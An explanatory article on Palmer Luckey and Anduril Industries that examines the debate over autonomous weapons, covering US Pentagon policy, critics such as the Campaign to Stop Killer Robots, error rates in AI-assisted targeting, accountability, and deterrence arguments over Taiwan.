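# Palmer Luckey, Anduril and the critics of AI-enabled weapons

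## Luckey, Anduril and what an autonomous weapon is

Palmer Luckey is an American entrepreneur who designed the Oculus Rift virtual-reality headset and in 2017 co-founded Anduril Industries, a company that makes drones, missiles, sensors and the software that directs them. He is also probably the best-known public advocate of autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Luckey argues that such weapons can be more ethical than the ones they replace, that they deter war, and that technology companies should work with the US military. Tech-worker activists, many ethicists and an international coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, dispute these claims. Much of the dispute depends on the factual question of when, during an attack, a person still makes any decisions.

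### From headsets to warheads

Luckey grew up in Long Beach, California, and built his first headset prototype at 17 in his parents' garage. A Kickstarter campaign for the Rift raised $2.4 million in 2012, and Facebook bought his company, Oculus VR, two years later for about $2 billion. He left Facebook in March 2017. Six months earlier, the press had reported that he had given about $10,000 to a pro-Trump group behind a billboard attacking Hillary Clinton. Luckey maintains that he lost his job because of the donation. Facebook denies this, and Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that the departure had nothing to do with political views.

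Anduril followed within weeks. Luckey's co-founders were Trae Stephens, an investor who had worked at the data-analysis company Palantir, Brian Schimpf, who became chief executive, Matt Grimm and Joe Chen. Stephens and Luckey shared a complaint: almost no start-ups with venture capital behind them sold to the Pentagon. (The Pentagon here means the US Department of Defense, which, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.)

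Anduril's business model differs from that of older arms makers. On a traditional "cost-plus" contract, the Pentagon specifies a weapon, reimburses the contractor for developing it and adds a profit. Anduril usually develops products with its own money, mostly raised from investors, and sells them finished. Luckey stresses one advantage of this model, which is that Anduril itself loses money when a project runs late. But Anduril has also paid to develop its weapons before it looks for buyers, so it has a direct commercial interest in persuading governments that they need this kind of weapon. It does sometimes develop weapons under contract. In January 2024, for instance, the US Air Force hired Anduril and four other companies to develop uncrewed combat aircraft.

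Anduril had about $2.2 billion in revenue in 2025 and employs roughly 7,000 people. In October 2026 it let staff sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $90 billion, up from $61 billion in May (Dina, 2026, *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*). That is around forty times its 2025 revenue, so investors are paying for weapons that Anduril has yet to sell.

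Anduril sold border surveillance equipment before it made weapons. Its first customer was US Customs and Border Protection, which tested and then bought solar-powered towers that spot people crossing the border. Anduril's software, Lattice, merged data from the towers' sensors and alerted agents to moving objects that looked like people. Steven Levy of *WIRED* profiled the company in 2018. When he interviewed Stephens in 2024, Levy reminded him that Anduril had said in 2018 that it would not build lethal weapons. Stephens did not dispute this, but replied that the company had responded to what it saw in the military and in the world, and that somebody was going to build these things anyway.

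Anduril moved into weapons gradually. In 2019 it announced the Anvil, a small quadcopter that destroys other drones by ramming them and carries no explosive. In 2021 it bought Area-I, the maker of the Altius, a winged drone that crews can fire from a tube on an aircraft, a helicopter or a truck. Anduril tested a live warhead on one version, the Altius-700M, in September 2023, and an explosive Anvil followed a month later. The company now also sells cruise missiles and a backpack drone, the Bolt-M, that can carry a warhead designed to kill people. Nearly all of these products use Anduril's Lattice software. Since the border towers, its basic job of picking objects of interest out of sensor data has changed much less than what happens after it finds one.

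### One engagement, step by step

Suppose that a base has Lattice-directed defences and a hostile drone approaches. An attack on that drone goes roughly as follows.

1. A radar picks up a small object several kilometres away, and a camera turns towards it.
2. Lattice merges the readings from all sensors into one moving track, and image-recognition software classifies the object as, say, a bird, a hobbyist's quadcopter or an attack drone.
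3. The software matches the track with a weapon that is in range and ready.
4. A person authorises the attack, or else the track meets conditions that a person set in advance.
5. The interceptor flies out and steers itself into the target with its own sensors.

A human is *in the loop* when they must approve each attack, and *on the loop* when the system attacks by itself while they watch and can stop it. The human is *outside the loop* when nobody is watching or nobody can intervene, for example because the enemy has jammed the radio link. In that case, the last human decision was to switch the system on in that place and at that time.

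Armies want more than the first arrangement because an attack by many drones leaves an operator little time to approve each shot. Twenty drones flying at 180 kilometres an hour, or 50 metres a second, arrive 100 seconds after radar detects them at five kilometres. An operator who approves attacks one by one has less than five seconds for each drone, since the interceptors also need time to fly. That is enough time to press a button, but probably not enough to check whether the software has classified the object correctly.

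The vocabulary of loops can mislead about how much control a person has. The person at the authorisation step sees a track, a label and a recommended weapon, all produced by software, and may contribute very little without an independent way to check the label. A commander who activates a system over an empty stretch of sea, knowing well what it will attack, may exercise a good deal of control even with no one in the loop. An essay on the defence site War on the Rocks makes a related argument from the military side, that "loop" language implies continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons lack, since nobody supervises an artillery shell in flight. The essay proposes talking instead about the human judgment exercised when someone authorises force before the weapon is deployed.

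Critics of autonomous weapons use a different standard, *meaningful human control*, which requires a person to understand the weapon and the situation well enough to judge an attack and answer for it. The two standards can give the same result for the stretch of sea, but not for a drone that searches a town for an hour. The commander has exercised judgment in sending the drone but can't foresee which vehicle it will hit.

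### What the products do without a person

A machine can fly itself and still not be an autonomous weapon. The operator of a Bolt-M drone, for example, marks a target and chooses an angle of attack, and the drone can then complete the attack without further help. Because a person picked the target, the Pentagon classes this sort of weapon as semi-autonomous. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target after launch (DefenseScoop, 2023).

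The Roadrunner is a jet-powered interceptor, about as tall as a person, that takes off and lands upright. Anduril designed it so that an operator can launch it at a suspicious object before anyone has identified it, and call it back to land if the alarm was false. Launching it doesn't commit the crew to an attack, as launching a missile normally does, so people have more time to decide whether to attack, though they may not use the time for that. One operator can supervise several Roadrunners.

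An Altius can fly to an area by itself and circle there while its sensors search. The Fury, an uncrewed jet that Anduril is building for the Air Force to accompany piloted fighters, made its first flight in October 2025 with no one steering it from the ground; the Air Force's stated intention is that a person will decide when it fires. In both cases the airframe tells an observer almost nothing about autonomy in the sense that matters here. That depends on who or what selects the target, which a software update or a change in the operator's settings can alter overnight. (All this describes what Anduril designed the machines to do, and some of them have failed in tests.)

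### What US policy requires

The United States neither forbids autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, contrary to what many people believe. The governing policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

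It does impose a design rule, a testing rule and a review. Designers must build the weapon so that the people who command and operate it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it keeps to the time and area its commander intended; if it can't, it must break off or request more input from the operator. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before the military fields it, the vice chairman, the policy under secretary and the under secretary for acquisition must all approve it.

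Some of Anduril's weapons can be exempt from this senior review, depending on how they work and are used. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the approval, so a Bolt-M whose operator picks each target is exempt. Autonomous weapons are also exempt if they defend a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attack, an operator supervises them, and they attack objects and not people. A Roadrunner guarding an airfield against drones would fit that description. An Altius that hunted for enemy vehicles and chose among them by itself would need both rounds of approval, even if it began as a semi-autonomous weapon and only its software had changed.

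Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the review is in practice. DefenseScoop (2023) recounted that in March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed to go through the review. The Pentagon has disclosed little about specific weapons since. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revision kept the ambiguous 2012 wording on "appropriate levels" of judgment. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive binds only the Pentagon, and not the CIA, the police or the border agencies, one of which gave Anduril its start.

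A newer text may already have replaced the directive described here. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires it to review the directive every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The memorandum generally aims to speed up the adoption of AI, but it also requires systems to be reliable, controllable and consistent with the chain of command.

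Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to the defense secretary a week after the signing to ask what analysis was behind such a quick rewrite. His concerns were largely military, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He worried that weaker testing could lead to American troops dying by friendly fire, and that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would close its bases to US forces.

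Congress is considering rules for the earlier steps of an engagement, where software produces the targets. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Other proposed provisions would write some of the testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* found the bill vague on what counts as human judgment. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, goes further and proposes treating the whole software-run chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. Under that definition, Lattice itself could count as part of a weapon, whichever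 drone it was used with. This seems closer to how the technology works than a rule that applies to each drone separately.

### The critics

The tech-worker activists are employees of technology companies who don't want their work used in weapons or surveillance, and the groups that organise them. They became prominent in 2018, when Google staff protested against their company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in drone footage. Anduril's border work also drew opponents. In 2019 Mijente, a Latino advocacy group, publicised a $13.5 million contract to install Anduril's systems at Marine Corps bases, one of them next to the Mexican border.

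The ethicists are mostly academic philosophers, lawyers and roboticists, and they disagree with one another. Some hold that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Others worry about a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine kills wrongly and nobody can fairly be blamed. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made an early, influential version of this argument in 2007. A minority, including the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, think machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, a view closer to Luckey's.

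The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that formed in 2012 and launched publicly in 2013. It has more than 250 member groups, including Human Rights Watch, one of its founders. It wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people, ban any others that people can't meaningfully control, and regulate the rest. Some weapons that fit the definition, such as a supervised interceptor that shoots down drones, could therefore remain legal. According to the Congressional Research Service, a growing number of states favour regulation or a ban. The Campaign's members doubt that Pentagon policy is an adequate substitute. In *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the department unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards, after it refused to accept an AI company's ban on using its models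 in fully autonomous weapons.

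## Are autonomous weapons more ethical than the weapons they replace?

Luckey (2025), in *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, a talk at the TED conference in April, opened and closed with an imagined Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and in between spoke mostly about his career, his company and deterrence. The moral argument came mainly in the questions afterwards, when the interviewer, Bilawal Sidhu, raised the view that nobody should build killer robots. Luckey answered that he loved killer robots, and went on to make four claims that don't stand or fall together:

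- A mine that can tell a school bus full of children from Russian armour is better than one that can't, so there is no "moral high ground" in keeping AI out of mines.
- Decisions in war are so hard that refusing a technology which could lead to better results is "an abdication of responsibility".
- Autonomous weapons are decades old. Luckey's examples were missiles that home in on enemy radars, the Aegis air-defence system on American destroyers, which can choose and fire at targets by itself, and the close-in weapons that protect ships from missiles and drones.
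- People should judge each use singly, asking whether it is ethical and whether somebody takes responsibility for it, and shouldn't write off the whole category.

The charge of abdication depends on the word "could", since it applies only if an autonomous weapon really does kill fewer civilians than the alternative. In that case, more civilians will die if the weapon is refused, and whoever refuses it should admit that. Luckey told the TED audience that AI increases precision and reduces collateral damage, but he gave no figures. Thubron, in *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*, quotes him on Fox News Sunday in 2025 arguing that anyone who kills must use the best technology available and be "as certain as you can". Most critics could agree with that and still conclude that the best technology available is AI that advises a person.

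Luckey had made a related argument at Pepperdine University in October 2024. According to Gizmodo's *‘I’m a Propagandist’*, he asked what moral victory there was in using larger bombs, with more collateral damage, because the rules forbade systems that could get past jamming and strike precisely. This is a good argument for a weapon that steers itself to a target a person has picked, but a much weaker one for a weapon that picks the target itself, because precision doesn't help if the target is wrong. Business Insider's *Anduril's Palmer Luckey slammed restrictions on AI use in the military* (2024) also reports that he blamed a "shadow campaign" at the United Nations, in which he said adversaries trick Western countries into giving up military AI. The best-known lobby for a treaty, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, works openly, and its member Human Rights Watch persistently criticizes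 the governments of Russia and China, though both may well welcome Western restraint.

Luckey told the same audience that he was a "propagandist" who would "twist the truth" to get people to believe what he needed them to. That is a reason to get the facts from other sources, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

It is harder to establish how much autonomy Luckey wants. In *Virtual reality, autonomous weapons and the future of war*, Scott-Stevenson describes an earlier talk in Sydney where he promised that Anduril's software would make no life-or-death decision without a person directly responsible for it. She found this at odds with his prediction, the same evening, of wars with billions of robots, too many for people to pilot individually. His co-founder Trae Stephens told the journalist Kara Swisher, in *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare* (2023), that he wanted a human in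 the loop. When TechCrunch contrasted the two men's views after the Pepperdine talk, an Anduril spokesperson denied that they disagreed. The spokesperson said Stephens meant that somebody should be accountable, not that a person should always make the decision. If so, the company uses "in the loop" to mean something much weaker than a person approving each attack.

Luckey responded to critics again on *60 Minutes* in May 2025. CBS News' *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military* reports that he likes to ask opponents whether NATO should carry squirt guns or slingshots. He said the real choice is between smart weapons and dumb ones, and that all of Anduril's weapons have a kill switch. But he also described a submarine that could carry out a mission lasting months without communicating with anyone. He listed its tasks as listening, hiding and following, and didn't mention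 firing. However, a kill switch couldn't stop the submarine if no signal could reach it.

Luckey's claim about American troops is stronger. In CBS News' *Anduril CEO unveils the Fury unmanned fighter jet*, he argues that having one person command a hundred aircraft risks far fewer American lives than putting a pilot in each. Critics rarely deny this, but they worry about the people the weapons could harm.

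### The mine and the school bus

The moral argument rests mostly on the mine example, and invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose 1,000 vehicles, 10 armoured and 990 civilian, drive down a road and each passes over a fresh mine. Plain anti-tank mines explode under anything heavy enough, so they hit all 1,000. Smart mines detect 99% of armoured vehicles and wrongly explode under 1% of civilian ones. They hit 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 armoured vehicles and 0.01 × 990 = 9.9 civilian ones, or about 10 of each.

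| What the army does | Armour hit | Civilian vehicles hit |
|---|---|---|
| Lays plain mines | 10 | 990 |
| Lays smart mines | about 10 | about 10 |
| Lays smart mines that alert a soldier, who catches nine false alarms in ten | about 10 | about 1 |
| Lays no mines | 0 | 0 |

The comparison with the plain mine clearly favours Luckey, because the AI spares 980 civilian vehicles and lets almost no armour through. But the autonomous mine does much worse than one with a soldier checking each alarm, hitting ten times as many civilian vehicles for the same military result. The US Army has fielded a munition of roughly this second kind, called Spider, which signals a soldier who decides whether to set it off. The comparison assumes that the soldier really checks. One who approves every alarm without looking brings the number of civilian hits back up to 10. And compared with laying no mines, an army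 using the autonomous mine destroys ten armoured vehicles but also ten civilian ones, any of which could be the school bus.

Where the army lays the mines matters as much as how good they are. If most civilians have fled and half the vehicles are armour, the same mines hit 495 armoured vehicles and 5 civilian ones. But an army that trusts its smart mines may also lay them where it would never have laid plain ones. If it mined a hundred roads like the first, it would hit 990 civilian vehicles, as many as plain mines would hit on one of them.

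The law limits which comparisons are relevant. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person. It doesn't ban anti-vehicle mines like Luckey's, with or without AI. The United States, Russia and China never joined the convention, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have recently left. A separate 1996 protocol, which binds all three big powers, allows anti-vehicle mines but forbids their indiscriminate use and requires feasible precautions to protect civilians.

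An army that laid plain mines on a road where 99 vehicles in 100 were civilian would almost certainly break that rule, so the smart mine has to be better than the lawful alternatives, a human decision or no mine at all. Luckey's comparison fits better where armies lay plain mines anyway, as Russia has done across much of Ukraine. There he could add that an electronic mine stops working when its battery dies, while a plain one can still kill a farmer thirty years later.

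### Old defences as a precedent

Luckey is right that armies have relied on autonomous weapons for decades, although he dates radar-homing missiles to before the Vietnam War, and American pilots first fired them during it. Armies therefore do not now follow the rule "never let a robot pull the trigger", and adopting it would mean giving up some useful defences.

Allowing autonomous weapons to attack missiles and radars doesn't by itself justify allowing them to hunt people. A ship's close-in gun fires at fast objects heading for the ship, usually over open water, and the crew aboard can switch it off. Almost nothing civilian moves like an incoming missile. The radar-homing missile is a better precedent for Luckey because it is an offensive weapon that flies far from its crew, but the signal of an air-defence radar is strong evidence that the target is military. No comparable signal distinguishes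 a fighter on foot from a farmer, a policeman or a soldier who is trying to surrender.

Fatal errors have occurred even in this favourable setting. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members, after the system classified the jet as an incoming missile.

### Which error rate?

In Stanford CIS's *Palmer Luckey's second act*, Peter Asaro, a professor at The New School and a spokesman for the Campaign, asks of Anduril, "What are the error rates for misidentifying things?" He adds that nobody really knows without being able to test the system. The Pentagon's directive requires tests, but no public results would let an outsider answer his question.

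A published error rate might not be very informative without a definition. The smart mine above wrongly attacks 1% of the civilian vehicles it encounters, but 50% of its attacks hit civilians. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the first number as the error rate, and a critic could truthfully cite the second. To compare the weapon with a soldier, one would also need to know how many civilians each encountered.

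Attackers must also distinguish military targets from civilians, which requires more than recognising objects. A tank is about the easiest case. People are harder, because the law protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and it protects civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, which can depend on what they intend. Even a camera that identifies a rifle perfectly may not show whether its owner is a militiaman or a shepherd.

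Luckey's best ally here is Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran Project Maven in its early days and then the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. At a mid-2026 Council on Foreign Relations panel, *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, Shanahan said he had sometimes felt that people set a higher bar for machines than for humans, as if humans made few mistakes. He thought only data could settle where the bar belongs, and he wanted the military to compare human performance, machine performance and the two together after the Iran war. That seems right. Without that data, neither Asaro nor Luckey can show whether Anduril's weapons are worse or better than soldiers.

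### Arkin's case for the machine

Ronald Arkin argued for better-than-human weapons long before Anduril existed, most fully in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He requires a machine to obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do, not perfectly, and he thinks soldiers set a low standard. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted to mistreating them.

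Arkin argues that because a robot doesn't need to protect itself, it can hold its fire until it has more information, where a frightened soldier would shoot first. It also has no anger and no dead friends to avenge. His argument treats strong feeling in combat largely as a source of crimes, whereas Luckey, speaking at Pepperdine, praised a "warrior class" of people excited about violence in pursuit of good aims.

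Arkin also points to errors caused by stress. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but men in the control room interpreted the data to fit the attack they expected and reported that the airliner was descending towards them.

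Arkin's proposed safeguard is an "ethical governor", software between the decision to attack and the weapon. It checks each proposed attack against encoded rules from the laws of war and the mission's own orders, estimates the likely harm to civilians, and blocks the attack unless the rules permit it. But the governor relies on descriptions from other software, so if that software has labelled a clinic as a barracks, the governor will treat an attack on it as lawful.

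Human Rights Watch argues that emotions restrain soldiers as well as inflame them. Troops sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. A machine would carry out a massacre if a government programmed it to, and governments that order massacres are unlikely to install a governor that would block them. Arkin is also more cautious than Luckey. He wants autonomous weapons for narrow missions and has supported a moratorium until they can meet his standard.

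### When AI helps to choose the targets

Nobody has published a direct comparison between autonomous weapons and soldiers. The nearest evidence comes from Gaza and Iran, where software proposed targets and people approved them. Those systems weren't fully autonomous, but their results can be used to test the claim that AI improves the choice of target.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the Council on Foreign Relations panel of a reported error rate of about 10% for Israel's AI targeting systems in Gaza. The figure comes from a 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants. The magazine's sources said intelligence staff had checked a sample of several hundred people and found that Lavender was right in about 90% of cases. It had marked as many as 37,000 people, so at that rate about 3,700 would have had no real link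 to a militant group, though the army didn't attack everyone on the list. Officers described spending around 20 seconds on each name.

They said that early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, a policy that a more accurate classifier would not have changed. The Israeli military disputes the account and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. In August 2025 the same magazine, with the *Guardian* and Local Call, reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, at a time when Gaza's health ministry counted some 53,000 deaths. By those counts, about five in six of the dead would have been civilians, or fewer if many fighters went unlisted. The military rejected these figures too. The figures don't isolate the effect of AI, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea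 that AI targeting makes war clean.

In Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven. They struck about 13,000 in the first 38 days. Feldstein knew of no published error rate for these strikes.

The worst known failure came on the first day, 28 February 2026. A UN fact-finding mission found that two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon hasn't published its own inquiry. Bloomberg, citing people involved in that inquiry, reported that Maven had recommended the site for attack, but not that the software ordered or carried out the strike. Military records still labelled the site as a facility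 of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Bloomberg's sources said that some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the specialists who assess harm to civilians never looked at the site.

That shows AI was involved, but not that it was the main cause. Shanahan, who spoke before Bloomberg's report, doubted that AI was to blame. He thought the site had probably come from an existing target database, and that people had failed to notice the school. Both accounts could be true if people made the original mistake and the software quickly passed it on to others who didn't catch it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that merely copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error", he said.

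Minab also provides some support for Luckey's side. Shanahan suggested that AI could in future compare a target list with sources such as Google Maps and flag a school. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Lewis thinks militaries rarely get tools for preventing civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. So far they have mostly asked for speed, and more strikes can cancel out a lower error rate, as with the hundred mined roads. The evidence from the two wars doesn't rule out a future weapon that spares civilians. But Luckey told the TED audience that AI reduces collateral damage, in the present tense, and the public evidence doesn't support that as a general claim.

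### Who answers for a wrongful death?

Robert Sparrow's article *Killer Robots* (2007) starts from the principle that in a just war somebody must be answerable for the deaths. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army of the risk, and couldn't predict everything a learning machine would do. The commander sent the aircraft, but the more autonomous it is, the less the order determines what happens. Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the commander, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.

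Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who presented the 2023 directive, gives the standard legal reply in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. American and international law essentially require human responsibility for the use of force, he says, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow, a radar-guided missile or an autonomous system. One could add that a commander who releases a weapon without knowing how it will behave is already to blame, whatever the weapon does next. This argument works well for weapons that engineers can test and confine to an area, and less well for the independent-minded machine that Sparrow imagined.

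But a legal duty doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer for a death. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a commander who believed a wrong label may have had neither. Minab suggests that human approval doesn't solve this problem. A person apparently made the final decision there, yet nine months later the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings. Luckey's own test is whether people take responsibility for the use of force, and outsiders can't apply it without seeing those findings.

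### Dignity

Better sensors and clearer laws would not answer one objection, which Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. Heyns granted that robots wouldn't kill out of panic or revenge. But he doubted that a machine, which has no morality and cannot die, could ever acceptably decide to kill a person, even an enemy soldier. He called on states to pause development until they had agreed on rules. The Campaign uses the term "digital dehumanisation" to mean that a machine reduces a person to a pattern in sensor data and acts on it.

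One reply is that attackers in war have rarely considered their victims as individuals. A gun crew shelling a map square, for example, has no particular person in mind. A family on a bus would surely prefer the weapon least likely to hit them to one with a thoughtful operator.

Still, a human attacker can show mercy that no law demands. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed, holding up his trousers. The shot would have been lawful, and a machine with Arkin's governor could have taken it. No test can determine how much the chance of mercy is worth against a lower error rate, so two people could agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree about whether to use it. The objection applies mainly to weapons that attack people, and hardly at all to a Roadrunner that destroys another drone. It also gives no reason to prefer a plain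 mine to a smart one, since no person decides whether to spare the victim of either.

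## Do autonomous weapons deter war?

Luckey says Anduril's core purpose is to foster peace, because China wouldn't start a war over Taiwan that it expected to lose. His argument relies on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail or bring unacceptable losses.

In his TED talk, Luckey told the story of the invasion twice. The first time, Chinese missiles knock out Taiwan's air bases, the United States runs out of precision munitions in eight days, and Taiwan falls within weeks. In the second version, autonomous drones that allies have already stationed nearby take off within seconds, uncrewed submarines and warships attack the invasion fleet, and no Chinese soldier gets ashore. The reasoning that connects the two stories goes roughly like this:

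1. The United States has too few weapons for a long war with China.
2. It can't catch up by building more of the same, because China has 232 times its shipbuilding capacity.
3. It could instead build simpler weapons in huge numbers, as Ford did in the Second World War when it finished a B-24 bomber every 63 minutes.
4. Those weapons must be autonomous, because there aren't enough people to steer each one and an enemy can jam the radio link.
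5. China would see that it was going to lose, and wouldn't attack.

### Checking the figures

Luckey gave no source for the eight days, but wargames by CSIS, a Washington think tank, produced similar figures. CSIS's *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* concluded that the United States would probably run out of some munitions, such as long-range precision-guided ones, in less than a week. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Run Out of Anti-Ship Missiles in a Fight With China* reports that LRASM, the main long-range anti-ship missile, ran out within a week in every game, and JASSM, a related cruise missile, ran out by the ninth day on average. Eight days is about right for these two important missiles, but wrong for precision munitions as a whole. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* found acceptable stocks of many others, including guided bombs that cost less than $100,000 each, though aircraft have to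 fly much closer to drop them.

A bigger problem is that Luckey's first story includes the missile shortage from the CSIS games but ends differently from most of them. According to Defense Daily, the United States, Japan and Taiwan repelled the invasion in most of the games, with heavy losses of ships, aircraft and lives.

The shortage has worsened since he spoke. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* reports that the war with Iran used up about half the Patriot and THAAD interceptors and about a third of the JASSMs and Tomahawk cruise missiles. Some of these take three years or more to replace.

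The figure of 232 comes from a Navy intelligence slide examined in *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China's 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity* (Trevithick, 2023). The slide compares about 23.25 million tons of Chinese capacity with less than 100,000 tons of American capacity. China's yards build merchant ships as well as warships, and the Navy said it hadn't intended the slide as a detailed study. The same slide projects 475 Chinese warships and other naval vessels in 2035 against 305 to 317 American ones, about one and a half times as many. The gap in shipbuilding capacity would matter mainly in a long war, when both sides had to replace their losses.

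Independent analysts accept much of the case for cheap uncrewed weapons. CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* recommends that the United States and Taiwan build hundreds of thousands of drones for "Hellscape", an American plan to slow an invasion by filling the Taiwan Strait with uncrewed weapons. One JASSM cruise missile costs roughly $2.5 million, about as much as 70 of the $35,000 LUCAS attack drones that American forces used against Iran. But CSIS also judges that drones are "not sufficient", since most lack the range, speed and payload of bombers and fighters. In its war games, crewed submarines did severe damage to Chinese ships.

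Luckey also wants to keep crews, but smaller ones. In an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), he called for a navy of about a thousand ships, most of them lightly crewed, with 120 people on an aircraft carrier instead of 5,000. He thought useful results would take five years and the really interesting ones ten.

His claim that the machines must be autonomous is partly right, because remote control fails when the enemy breaks the link. In Ukraine both armies now fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, but the cables reach only a few tens of kilometres, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. However, once an operator has picked a ship, a missile can home in on it without a link at the end of its flight. A machine has to pick its own target only if operators lose contact before they have found the fleet, which seems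 quite possible in this war.

The open sea is also a fairly good place to let software identify targets. Luckey told the Hoover audience that he would bet his life on software telling a Chinese destroyer from a fishing boat. It probably can, but China also has a large maritime militia, much of which operates from fishing boats. Software could recognise every fishing boat correctly and still fail to distinguish the ones taking part in the invasion.

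### When do countries fight?

Luckey's premise is that countries go to war only when they "disagree as to who the victor will be". The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey made nearly the same argument in *The Causes of War* (1973), and the political scientist James Fearon examined it formally in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon asked why countries fight at all, since war destroys things and there should usually be some settlement that both sides prefer.

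Suppose that countries A and B dispute something worth 1 in total. A thinks it would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost it a. Fighting is then worth p − a to A, which will accept any share at least that large. B puts A's chance of winning at q and its own cost of war at b, so it will concede any share up to q + b. A deal exists if A's minimum is no more than B's maximum, that is, if

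p − q ≤ a + b.

For a deal to exist, the disagreement must be no larger than the two sides' combined costs. If they agree completely, p − q is zero and a deal always exists, which is Luckey's premise.

| Situation | p | q | Cost to A, to B | A's minimum | B's maximum | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War is costly | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Yes |
| War is cheap | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 | No |
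| War is cheap, but each side can see the other's strength | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.53 | Yes |
| War is cheap for B and costly for A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25, 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.45 | Yes |

Visible strength can prevent a war by narrowing the disagreement about who would win, as Luckey says. But machines that replace crews also reduce the losses a country expects from fighting, which can rule out a peaceful settlement that both sides would otherwise have accepted, as his critics say. The same weapon can have both effects, and which is stronger depends a lot on the weapon. Drones stationed on Taiwan's coast to sink landing ships greatly increase an invader's expected losses, while long-range uncrewed bombers might reduce the losses their owner expects from attacking.

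Autonomous weapons may also be a poor way to show strength. A rival can count destroyers in satellite images, but those images don't show whether a drone's software still works under jamming. Fearon thought that disagreements persist because governments know their own strength better than their rivals do and have reasons to bluff about it or hide it. Luckey says Anduril has a second showroom open only to government customers, but the products in it can't deter China unless China finds out about them.

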